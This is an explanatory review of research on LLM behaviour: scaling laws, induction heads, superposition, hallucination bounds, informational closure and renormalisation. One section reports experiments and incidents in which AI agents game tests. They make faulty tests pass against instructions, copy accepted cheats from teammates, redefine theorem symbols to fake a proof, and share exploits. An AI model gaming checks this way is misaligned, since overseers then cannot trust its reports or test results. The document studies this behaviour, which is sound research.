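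Most of the other studies use different models, data and tests, so their explanations have rarely been compared on the same evidence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the cause as still open and offers a benchmark of eight kinds of misconduct, with a harmless control for each dataset. Marks and colleagues also acknowledge behaviour that doesn't look like any human character, such as models claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They attribute such mistakes to the model simulating the Assistant badly. This is plausible, but poor simulation could be used to explain any behaviour that doesn't fit their account, so they need independent evidence of when the simulation is poor.

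### How cheating spreads among agents

Conduct can also change without any fine-tuning when models work in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

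GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

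An accepted cheat could influence agents by giving them permission or by showing them a method. Permission alone can lead agents to cheat. When lone agents had no cheat to copy but read one sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty record and without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Seeing a method also seems to lead some agents to cheat without permission. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

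The influence of seeing an accepted cheat lasted within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen one earlier cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but it reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

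The 44% and 2% measure more than copying. At most six agents in each network bordered the planted cheater, about 3% of the live agents, so most of the 11% who cheated at first probably hadn't seen anyone cheat. One likely reason they cheated is that they had seen honest teammates fail. In a separate experiment, Vaid found that 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule despite the planted cheater, and nobody has explained why.

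### A theory of spread or a description?

Vaid compares the results with research on social norms, in which people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. That gives a reason to expect the general pattern, but a theory of spread should also let someone calculate what will happen in a new situation. The simplest candidate comes from epidemics. Suppose each accepted cheat has the same independent chance of persuading an agent. If $h_k$ is the share who remain honest after seeing $k$ cheats, then

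$$h_k = h_0\left(\frac{h_1}{h_0}\right)^k$$

Vaid's figures for zero and one cheat fix the formula, and the figures for three can test it:

| Model | Cheated after seeing none | After one | After three | Formula for three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 89% |

The formula overestimates the effect of repetition, most clearly for Terra. One cheat may already show agents how to cheat and suggest that it is allowed, so further copies add little. Alternatively, cheating may be much more tempting on some problems than on others, so the agents still honest after one cheat are mostly working on problems where cheating is unattractive. Separate curves for each problem would help decide between these explanations.

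Vaid recorded a prediction interval for each hypothesis before each experiment. Results inside these intervals would suggest that the regularities carry over to similar set-ups. A harder test would be to measure how single agents respond to cheats and failures, then use the results to predict whether and how cheating spreads through a network, including on the problem where nobody cheated. Vaid also suggests deleting rejected cheats from the shared record. If agents copy these cheats mainly for the method, deleting them should stop most of the remaining spread.

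Real incidents show why the cause of spread is hard to identify outside an experiment. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that redefined the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. In another case, agents shared exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem in most of the experiments by choosing what each agent saw.

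## Attempts to connect one scale to another

A theory that used the responses of single agents to predict how cheating spreads through a network of agents would connect two scales. Most local theories cover only one scale, such as scaling laws, which describe the loss, and attribution graphs, which describe circuits. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability to support each other, which requires explanations that connect scales. A few such explanations exist, and researchers have tested some of them.

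### Induction heads and the use of context

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more context. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures this improvement as the gap between a model's average loss on the 50th token and on the 500th, and calls it in-context learning. The paper suggests that most in-context learning comes from one kind of circuit.

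Each attention layer of a transformer contains several heads that work in parallel, and the circuit consists of two heads from different layers. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches the word "Mrs" again. Treating each word as one token, the circuit works like this:

1. The first head adds to every token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" now carries the information that it followed "Mrs".
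2. At the second "Mrs", the other head, called the *induction head*, finds the earlier token whose record matches "Mrs". This is "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" forward, which makes it more likely as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence, but it can make predictions worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Potter" appears after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley". Models got worse at predicting "Potter" there after they formed induction heads.

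Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the gap between the loss at the 50th token and the lower loss at the 500th grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed in both small and large models. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The change also produced a visible bump in the overall loss curve, so Olsson and colleagues think it could help connect the study of circuits to the study of scaling laws.

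Timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads cause the improvement. Models may learn at this point to combine heads from different layers in many ways, with induction heads as only one result. Two experiments provide better evidence:

- **Changing the architecture.** A one-layer transformer can't build the circuit, and its use of context barely improves in training. When the team let each head use information about the previous token directly, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier than before.
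- **Removing the heads.** In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared without the induction heads. It also fell in small models with MLP layers, but there the team considers the evidence that induction heads do most of the work only suggestive.

The team did not remove heads from its full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so the evidence for those models is mainly correlational. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) later found that suppressing the formation of induction heads during training made the in-context score worse, while encouraging it made the score better. This strengthens the causal claim but doesn't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on induction heads.

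### What else drives in-context learning

Part of the difficulty is that "in-context learning" also means doing a new task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt, and the two abilities may have different causes. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes this second ability mainly to "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, and finds that few of these are also induction heads.

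In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe a second type of induction head, which copies whole words rather than single tokens and is responsible for tasks such as translating a word. When they disabled the single-token heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

Larger models seem to have more alternatives to induction heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences, while a model with 3 billion still did better than chance. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) concludes that Llama-3.1-8B combines copying with a representation of the structure that generated the sequence.

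The balance can also change during training. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tracked heads in OLMo-2-7B that favour a copied answer. The heads' direct contribution peaked after 9 billion tokens and had fallen by more than 85% after 336 billion. Olsson and colleagues had warned that the mechanism could change even if the gap between early and late tokens stayed constant.

Copying does not require exactly this circuit either. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), researchers penalised the attention pattern typical of induction heads, and the models learned to copy by reading the same information from neighbouring positions. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the MLP block in the same layer as the strongest induction head harmed copying about as much as removing the head, or more. But an MLP block is much larger than one head, so this comparison is weak evidence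 about which matters more.

The link between induction heads and loss is therefore strong for small models and for exact repetition. Induction heads probably also explain much of the bump in the loss curve of larger models. They now seem unlikely to account for most in-context learning in a fully trained large model, especially learning a task from examples.

### Power laws from many abrupt steps

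When a model forms induction heads, the change is visible in its loss curve because so much text repeats itself. Learning to add would barely change the curve, since few tokens depend on addition. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that models learn everything in discrete steps. In the model they propose, each piece of knowledge or skill, called a *quantum*, is either learned or not. The most frequently needed quanta are learned first, and a smooth scaling curve is the average of many small jumps.

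To derive a power law, they assume that the frequencies of the skills follow one. Let $p_k$ be the share of tokens that depend on the $k$-th most common skill, with $p_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Suppose each token depends on a single skill, and its loss is $b$ before the model learns that skill and $a$ afterwards. A model with the first $n$ skills then has the loss

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \text{constant}\times n^{-\alpha}$$

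If $\alpha$ is 1, for example, 5.8% of tokens still depend on an unlearned skill after the model has learned 10 skills, and 0.6% after 100.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the model size $N$, and the reducible loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. This is the parameter term of the usual scaling law. For data, they assume that a model needs some fixed number of examples to learn a skill. The rarest skill it can learn from $D$ tokens then has a frequency proportional to $1/D$, so $n \propto D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ and the data exponent is

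$$\beta = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

The two fits to the Chinchilla data give $\alpha$ as about 0.34 and 0.35, so $\beta$ should be about 0.25 or 0.26. That is close to the 0.28 from the 2022 fit but well below the 0.37 from the corrected one.

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. The loss on each subtask dropped suddenly at a different time, while the average loss fell smoothly. The predicted exponents were only roughly right. For the fall in loss with training steps, the theory predicted an exponent of 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45 because the networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected.

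The evidence from language is weaker. In the Pythia family of open models, the loss on some tokens fell suddenly at one model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues can explain this by saying that most tokens depend on several skills. They acknowledge that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is learned in discrete steps.

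They also tried to identify individual skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients, which attribution methods also use to compare examples. One group consisted of tokens that continue a numbered sequence. If the groups are skills, a graph of group size against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of $-(1+\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the scaling exponent. The Pythia exponent of 0.083 gives a predicted slope of −1.08, and they measured −1.24.

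This is a very lenient test. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and on the artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. The 0.083 also appears to come from a fit without an irreducible loss. The Chinchilla value of 0.35, from a fit that includes one, would imply a slope of −1.35, which agrees with −1.24 just as well. They also left out tokens that a model could predict by copying a repeated phrase, so the test excluded the best-documented abrupt skill in language models.

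Other researchers have questioned the details. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. According to *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), the hypothesis largely leaves out how skills build on one another.

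Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, try to fix this last weakness. In their version, the time to learn a skill is proportional to $\kappa/p$, where $p$ is how often the skill is needed and $\kappa$ is how hard it is to learn given the skills the network already has. For example, computing $x^8$ is easier to learn for a network that can already square numbers. They also trained a small transformer to write numerals as English words and used its training history to identify 13 candidate skills. A simpler model built from these skills predicted the same next token as the transformer 85% of the time. They have not tested the approach on ordinary text.

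### Power laws from overlapping features

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore derive a power law without assuming one in the data. They start from superposition and the overlap it creates between feature directions.

Consider a direction of length 1 in a space with $m$ perpendicular axes, where $m$ is the width of the model. The squares of its $m$ coordinates add up to 1, so on average each is $1/m$. The squared overlap between two unrelated directions is therefore also about $1/m$. Interference adds an error proportional to this squared overlap whenever a feature is present. If feature $i$ appears with frequency $p_i$, the total is

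$$L_{\text{interference}} \approx \sum_i p_i\,\frac{c}{m} = \frac{c\sum_i p_i}{m}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The frequencies affect only the size of the loss, and the exponent is always 1. Doubling the width halves this part of the loss whether a few features are very common or all are about equally common.

They checked this by training a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. The exponents for three frequency distributions were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. The argument no longer holds if the frequencies are very unequal. When the $\alpha$ used above is greater than 0.5, the exponent rises to about $2\alpha$. They found this rule by experiment and can only partly explain it.

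They tested real models from four open families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the output matrix as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. After they accounted for the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, the loss fell with width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models. Both are slightly below the predicted value of 1.

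Tokens are a convenient substitute for features, but LLMs presumably have many features that don't correspond to single tokens. A bigger problem is that wider models in these families usually have more layers too, so some of the improvement may come from depth. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, separate the two:

$$L = E + \frac{A_1}{m} + \frac{A_2}{\ell} + \frac{B}{T^{1/3}}$$

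Here $\ell$ is the number of layers, $T$ measures the amount of training, $E$ is again the irreducible loss, and $A_1$, $A_2$ and $B$ are fitted constants. The number of parameters is roughly $12m^2\ell$. If width and depth grow in proportion, both grow as $N^{1/3}$, so the loss should fall as $N^{-1/3}$. The Chinchilla fits of 0.34 and 0.35 are close to this exponent. The separate effects of width and depth are less certain, as Liu and Gore acknowledge for Pythia, which covers a limited range of sizes.

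Their formula also implies a data exponent of 1/3, about twice the value Cagnetta and colleagues derived from the statistics of text. Liu and Gore suggest that the statistics of the data may govern early training, when the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that the 1/3 law applies once the predictions become sharply peaked.

### Can both explanations of scaling be true?

The two accounts conflict as explanations of the same term in the scaling law. Under the quantisation hypothesis, the exponent depends on how common different skills are, but under the superposition account it doesn't. The published exponents for LLMs aren't enough to establish which is correct. An exponent of 0.91 in width corresponds to about 0.36 in parameters, more than four times the 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured, yet both studies used Pythia models. Much of the difference probably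 comes from whether the fitted curve was allowed to level off, and estimates of where it levels off are unreliable.

The superposition paper treats the hypothesis as a special case. A network with little superposition represents the most common features and drops the rest, so its loss is the total frequency of the dropped features, the same sum that Michaud and colleagues used. LLMs appear to have strong superposition, which is evidence that the special case doesn't apply to them. But this evidence concerns how models represent tokens, and a model that represents every token could still lack skills such as addition.

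Both mechanisms could therefore operate at once. Part of the loss might come from missing skills and part from interference. The part that falls more slowly as models grow would then make up most of the loss in the largest models. Alternatively, models might learn skills abruptly during training, while interference limits how well a fully trained model of a given width can perform.

Each account has passed tests on data that suit it. Minniti and colleagues trained networks of ten widths on artificial tasks whose frequencies they controlled, and the exponents followed the frequencies to within 6%. In the toy model of superposition they stayed near 1. A decisive experiment would train the same kind of transformer on language-like text, with the frequencies of the skills under the experimenter's control, and vary only the width. At fixed depth the number of parameters grows as $m^2$, so the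 quantisation hypothesis predicts an exponent of $2\alpha$ in width. If each skill corresponds to one feature, the predictions are:

| $\alpha$ of the skill frequencies | Reducible loss left after a tenfold increase in width: quantisation | The same: superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 6% | 6% |

The choice of data matters because above 0.5 the two theories predict the same exponent, as the last row shows. All the models would need enough training for width to be the main limit on their loss. Liu and Gore already recommend measuring how the coefficients change when the data is varied in controlled ways, and the same runs could test whether the exponents stay fixed.

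The experimenters could also look at each skill separately. If the quantisation hypothesis is right, a wider model should master additional skills and do about as well as before on the others. If interference is the main limit, the wider model should get slightly better at nearly everything.

### Two accounts of false statements

The statistical bound and the known-name circuit both concern false statements, but they mostly explain different ones. The bound applies to a pretrained model that continues text, while the circuit is part of a model trained as an assistant and controls when that model declines to answer.

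Some errors therefore fit only one of the two accounts. The bound explains why a pretrained model invents a stranger's birthday, and the circuit is irrelevant there because the model doesn't decline questions by default. The circuit may explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answer about Karpathy's papers, but the singleton rate doesn't.

The two accounts define errors differently. *Innovation* points out that the 2023 version of the bound has no standard of truth other than the source of the training text. Under that version's definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version is closer to ordinary usage, since it starts from a set of valid statements and a set of errors.

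Both accounts apply to obscure facts about familiar people. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. The title may be rare in the training data even though his name appears on many papers. If so, the bound would explain why the chatbots had no reliable answer, and a circuit like Haiku's would explain why they answered anyway. This explanation is speculative because the study examined only the chatbots' answers.

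The two accounts are compatible, but neither implies the other. The bound holds for any program that learns from text, so it can't predict a particular circuit, and the circuit doesn't determine how often a model will be wrong. The circuit does fill a gap in the statistical theory, because it shows one way a real network can escape the bound, by declining to answer more often than people do in its training text.

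Together they suggest a prediction that does not follow from either alone. Before assistant training, errors should depend mainly on how often the *fact* appears in the data. Afterwards, to the extent that the circuit responds to names, errors should also depend on how often the *name* appears. The model should then give the most false answers on rare facts about well-known people, and refuse more often when asked about little-known people. Researchers could test this on an open model with public training data by counting names and facts separately and comparing the model's errors before and after assistant training.

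## What the cases share, where they differ, and when detail can be left out

Most local theories connect less easily than the two accounts of false statements do, but the same four questions apply to all of them. For nine cases, the answers are roughly these:

| Case | What it predicts | Where it holds | Fit to real LLMs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Average loss, from model size and data | Well-tuned models near the sizes used for the fit | Close within that range, uncertain beyond it | Which abilities come with a given loss |
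| μP | How the best learning rate changes with width | Early training, and later training with suitable weight decay | Good in tests up to several billion parameters | The best learning rate itself |
| Central flows | Average path of the weights and size of their swings | Full-batch training without momentum | Untested, though many small GPT-style models train at the edge | Why networks sharpen |
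| Linearised networks | Effect of a training example on an output | Single small steps and some fine-tuning | Good for ranking examples, poor for measuring their influence | How features form in pretraining |
| Bound on false statements | Minimum error rate on arbitrary facts | Calibrated models before post-training | Unchecked on leading LLMs | Reasoning errors, and any mechanism |
| Modular addition | The algorithm, and the effect of altering it | One small trained network | Does not apply, though LLMs may add in a related way | Why training led to this algorithm |
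| Attribution graphs | Intermediate steps on one prompt | Prompts where the transcoder's errors are small | Satisfying for about a quarter of prompts on one model | How attention chooses what to read |
| Personas | Direction in which a narrow lesson changes wider conduct | Training data that suggest a kind of character | Fits many fine-tuned models, with exceptions | Size of the change, and the cues that bring it out |
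| Spread of cheating | More cheating after agents see an accepted cheat | Some models, in set-ups like the experiments | Measured directly on commercial models | How far it spreads in a new network |

The numerical predictions from these theories are mostly of totals and averages, such as the loss over a whole body of text. Theories about meaning or behavior mostly predict the direction of a change, or a sequence of steps that someone then has to check. The bound on false statements is an exception because it puts a number on something that depends on meaning. The bound comes from counting facts in the training data and ignores the network. Modular addition is another exception, but the task itself is a formula.

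None of the nine theories starts from only the architecture, data, objective and learning rule. Scaling laws need a set of smaller training runs, μP needs a tuned proxy, and central flows assume progressive sharpening. Nanda's team got the key frequencies from the trained network. The bound on false statements takes the model's calibration as an input. So these theories don't replace training. At best, they let a developer do a few small runs instead of many large ones, or learn more from a model that already exists.

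Most entries under "where it holds" came from experiments, often after people had begun to rely on the theory. Users of μP, for example, learned only later that its correction stops being necessary partway through training. The conditions for the bound on false statements are instead part of the theorem, but it is hard to check whether a particular model meets them.

### When a summary is enough

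Leaving out details is no fault if they make no difference to the answer. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, give this idea an exact form, which they call *informational closure*. Let $X$ be the detailed state of a system and $Z$ a coarse summary of it. The summary is closed if

$$I(Z_{\text{past}};\,Z_{\text{future}}) = I(X_{\text{past}};\,Z_{\text{future}})$$

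where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In other words, someone who knows only the summary's history can predict its future as well as someone who knows every detail.

One example is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one of the $n$ molecules, chosen at random, moves to the other chamber with probability $q$. $X$ is the location of every molecule, and $Z$ is the number on the left. With ten molecules, seven of them on the left, and $q = 0.5$, the count falls by one with probability $0.5 \times 7/10 = 0.35$, rises by one with probability 0.15, and otherwise stays the same. These probabilities are the same whichever seven molecules are on the left, so the count is closed.

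The count is no longer enough for the best prediction if one molecule is heavy and moves with a probability of only 0.1 when picked. With seven molecules on the left, the count then falls with probability 0.31 if the heavy molecule is among them and 0.35 if it isn't. Past counts give some evidence of where the heavy molecule is but don't determine it, so the detailed state predicts slightly better. A theorist could accept the small error or remove it by adding the heavy molecule's position to the summary, which would still have only two variables instead of ten.

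Prediction doesn't guarantee control, as the barometer shows. Rosas and colleagues therefore also define *causal closure*. A summary is causally closed if it includes every difference that matters to its own future, so controlling it doesn't require adjusting finer details. They prove that a summary has one kind of closure exactly when it has the other, but $X$ must include everything relevant. If $X$ recorded needles and storms but not air pressure, a barometer could pass the test and still be useless for preventing storms. This is less of a worry with neural networks, where researchers can record everything.

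Rosas and colleagues also found closure in a neural network, though of a far simpler kind than an LLM. A Hopfield network stores patterns of on and off units and recovers them from partial versions. Let $Z^\mu$ measure how well the current activity matches stored pattern $\mu$, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), and let $p_j^\mu$ be the value of unit $j$ in that pattern. The input to unit $j$ is then

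$$h_j = \sum_\mu p_j^\mu Z^\mu$$

The current matches are therefore enough to predict the next ones. For a network with 1,000 units and five patterns, that means tracking five numbers instead of 1,000. This works because the designer builds the weights directly from the patterns. Nobody has a comparable formula for the weights of an LLM.

A summary can be closed without being interesting. Pure noise is closed because no detail helps to predict it, and a summary that never changes is closed too. *Emergence*, a 2025 review of the concept across the sciences, says it is unclear how closure relates to the view that an emergent phenomenon must be new.

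Measuring closure in an LLM would be very hard. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their theory isn't straightforward to apply to data from large systems, and their proofs assume that a system's statistics stay the same over time, which isn't true of a network in training. Trying every possible summary is infeasible because the number of ways to group states grows so quickly, from 52 for five states to 115,975 for ten.

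We can still use the idea to test a local theory informally, by asking whether finer detail would improve its predictions. By this test, loss is an incomplete summary of ability when models come from different developers, because Ivanov predicted their scores better by adding their release dates. An average alignment score is a poor summary of a model whose misalignment returns when it is given a Python template. Central flows do well because they keep only the average path and the size of the swings, yet still match the real weights closely.

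A count of cheaters would probably not be enough to predict what happens in Vaid's networks of agents, because their arrangement matters too. Ten cheaters who are all one another's neighbours reach fewer honest agents than ten scattered ones. By contrast, Rosas and colleagues describe a model of refugee movements in which, under certain conditions, the number of people at each location is enough. Everyone at a location follows the same rule, whoever their neighbours are.

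### Sorting details into relevant and irrelevant

Closure is a test for a summary that someone already has. *Renormalisation*, a family of methods from physics, is a way to construct one. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose adapting it to neural networks. Each round has two steps:

1. **Coarse-grain.** Average out or otherwise eliminate the finest details.
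2. **Rescale.** Change the units so that the new description has the same form as the old one and still gives the right large-scale measurements.

Over many rounds some quantities grow, and physicists call these *relevant*. *Irrelevant* quantities shrink, and *marginal* ones stay about the same.

A simple example starts with a long list of independent draws from any ordinary distribution. We coarse-grain the list by adding the draws in pairs, which halves its length, and rescale by dividing each sum by $\sqrt{2}$.

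| Property of the distribution | After one round | After ten rounds | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | × 1.41 | × 32 | Relevant |
| Variance | Same | Same | Marginal |
| Skewness (lopsidedness) | ÷ 1.41 | ÷ 32 | Irrelevant |

Finer properties of the shape shrink even faster. After enough rounds the distribution is close to a bell curve whatever it looked like at the start, and only the mean and variance still matter. Physicists call it *universality* when systems that differ in detail behave alike on a large scale.

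Greenspan and colleagues have several reasons to hope for something similar in neural networks. Language models have to track things that change slowly, such as the topic and the speaker, as well as the grammar of the current phrase. Diffusion models have a natural scale, the amount of noise, because noise destroys a picture's textures before its overall composition. Larger sparse autoencoders split a feature for scientists into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, much as a finer resolution separates things that looked the same. In physics, different procedures often lead to the same large-scale theory, so researchers may not have to find the one correct procedure.

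Another reason detail can be left out is that a few directions inside a network often account for most of its behaviour, with a long tail of weak ones. Whether the tail can be ignored depends on the question. In the small language models used to study μP, it hardly affected the best learning rate but greatly affected the loss.

The main obstacle, which Greenspan and colleagues admit, is that networks lack an obvious notion of scale. In physics the scale is usually distance or energy, and most things interact mainly with their neighbours. In a network, "near" could mean adjacent tokens or similar activations. Candidates include the length of text, the strength of a direction and the depth of a layer, and the right scale may be some combination. Width and dictionary size don't qualify, because they affect which structure a network or tool ends up with, rather than measuring scale within it.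 The rescaling step is also a problem, since a network's quantities have no units and nobody knows what should replace them.

The proposal is a research agenda, supported so far mostly by resemblances. Greenspan and colleagues want to start with a toy model that has a known hierarchy of features and then build a tool for real models, just as superposition research went from toy models to sparse autoencoders. A convincing early result would be a scheme that predicts which directions one can delete from a trained transformer without changing a chosen behaviour.

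### Limits in a different order

Theorists often remove detail by letting a number go to infinity, as the theory behind μP does with width. A real LLM is large in several respects at once, and the answer can depend on which number goes to infinity first. For example, the fraction $n/(n+D)$ approaches 1 if $n$ grows while $D$ stays fixed, but approaches 0 if $D$ grows while $n$ stays fixed. Both limits are correct, but neither describes a system in which $n$ and $D$ are equal, where the fraction is 1/2 however large they are.

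This is one way to understand what happened to μP's learning-rate rule. In a batch of $B$ tokens, each token's gradient gets a weight of $1/B$. A token's own gradient lines up with its input, so at width $n$ its effect on that token is proportional to $n/B$. If the other tokens' gradients are unrelated to it, as they mostly are after the early part of training, each has an effect of about $\sqrt{n}/B$, and roughly $B$ of them with random signs add up to $\sqrt{B}$ times as much. The ratio of a token's own effect to everyone else's is then

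$$\frac{n/B}{\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{n}/B} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{B}}$$

With infinite width and a fixed batch, only the token's own gradient matters, as the derivation assumes. With a width of 4,096 and a batch of a million tokens, the ratio is about 0.06.

Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether finite networks are properly understood as approximations to infinite ones. Theorists can avoid choosing which of two numbers to take to infinity first by letting both grow at a fixed ratio, which then becomes a variable in the theory. Engineers do something similar with the Reynolds number, which combines a pipe's diameter with the speed, density and viscosity of the fluid in it. They can't calculate the path of a turbulent fluid, but the number indicates whether the flow will be turbulent. Simon and colleagues hope the theory of hyperparameters will provide similarly useful combinations, and one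 is already in use. If someone training a network with ordinary gradient descent doubles both the learning rate and the batch size and takes half as many steps, training follows nearly the same path, so it depends mainly on the ratio of the two settings. For optimisers such as Adam, a theoretical argument suggests that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size instead.

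### What learning mechanics doesn't attempt

Learning mechanics is the most ambitious programme for a coarse theory of training, but some critics doubt it would amount to a theory of deep learning even if it succeeded. One reviewer of Simon and colleagues' paper argues that the field has mostly re-derived facts experimenters already knew, with the notable exception of the rules for scaling hyperparameters. The reviewer adds that learning mechanics doesn't try to cover everything, and that it offers no hope of finding the algorithm a particular network has learned, let alone of auditing that network.

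There is little disagreement about scope, since Simon and colleagues don't want a theory of everything and expect theirs to break down in many small or handcrafted cases. Their theory of training could help auditors indirectly by showing when interpretability researchers' assumptions hold, such as that features correspond to directions and that a circuit occupies a particular part of the network. This would make auditing tools more trustworthy but wouldn't replace the audit itself.

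The complaint about re-deriving known facts is harder to answer. Simon and colleagues ask for patience because the successes of deep learning are recent, the field has grown, experiments are quick, and major sciences usually take decades to develop. These are reasons to expect progress, but they don't show that any has been made. A better defence is that some of the explanations make predictions that a wrong theory would be very unlikely to get right. Central flows, for example, predict the path of a network's weights without fitting any constants.

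A commenter on the review drew a different conclusion from the same record. The commenter finds the theory impressive but thinks its failure to connect with the leading models suggests that researchers are looking in the wrong place and need a theory of data. The commenter compares the theory's successes to the fact that each firing neuron in a brain must set off about one other on average, since otherwise activity would die out or turn into a seizure. This fact is illuminating, but it holds whatever the brain is thinking about. Likewise, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows how to work that out from the loss functions of the three tasks alone.

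The commenter also appealed to the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that no learning method beats the others on average over all possible problems. So if LLMs generalise well, the data and the tasks must share some structure. The reviewer replied that the theorems imply as much about the learner as about the data, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of text. The reviewer also asked why a theory of data should be useful if the theory of learning hasn't been, and pointed out that the toy models of superposition, with much simpler mathematics, led to tools that at least one leading company uses.

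Simon and colleagues answer that the field needs both theories. They suspect that models often learn from a small set of statistics of the data, and they want to know which ones. The cases so far support them. Cagnetta's team derived the data exponent from two statistics of text, which is the kind of result the commenter wants. But these statistics determine the exponent only for the right kind of learner, and the team expects the derivation to fail for shallow networks.

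Some people object that working on the theory is pointless because AI will understand itself before humans do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that human experts will be involved in any breakthrough, though rapid progress in AI could prove this forecast wrong. Another of their replies, which doesn't depend on the forecast, is that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand, unless they trust the systems to police themselves.

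### Averages and rare failures

Simon and colleagues say the emerging theory prioritises accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous bounds on the worst case. That priority is right for choosing a learning rate but much less suitable for safety. If a model does something disastrous on one token in a million, and this raises the loss on that token from 2 to 20, the average loss rises by 0.000018, which is too little to detect with any scaling law.

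When a gas's average behavior is predictable, extreme departures from it are also very unlikely. If 100 molecules move independently between two equal chambers, the chance of finding them all on the left is about 1 in $10^{30}$. But an LLM's failures may not be independent, because users search for prompts that cause them, and one cue can set off a whole class of them.

Random testing is a limited remedy. If 10,000 random prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million prompts a day would produce about 30,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones.

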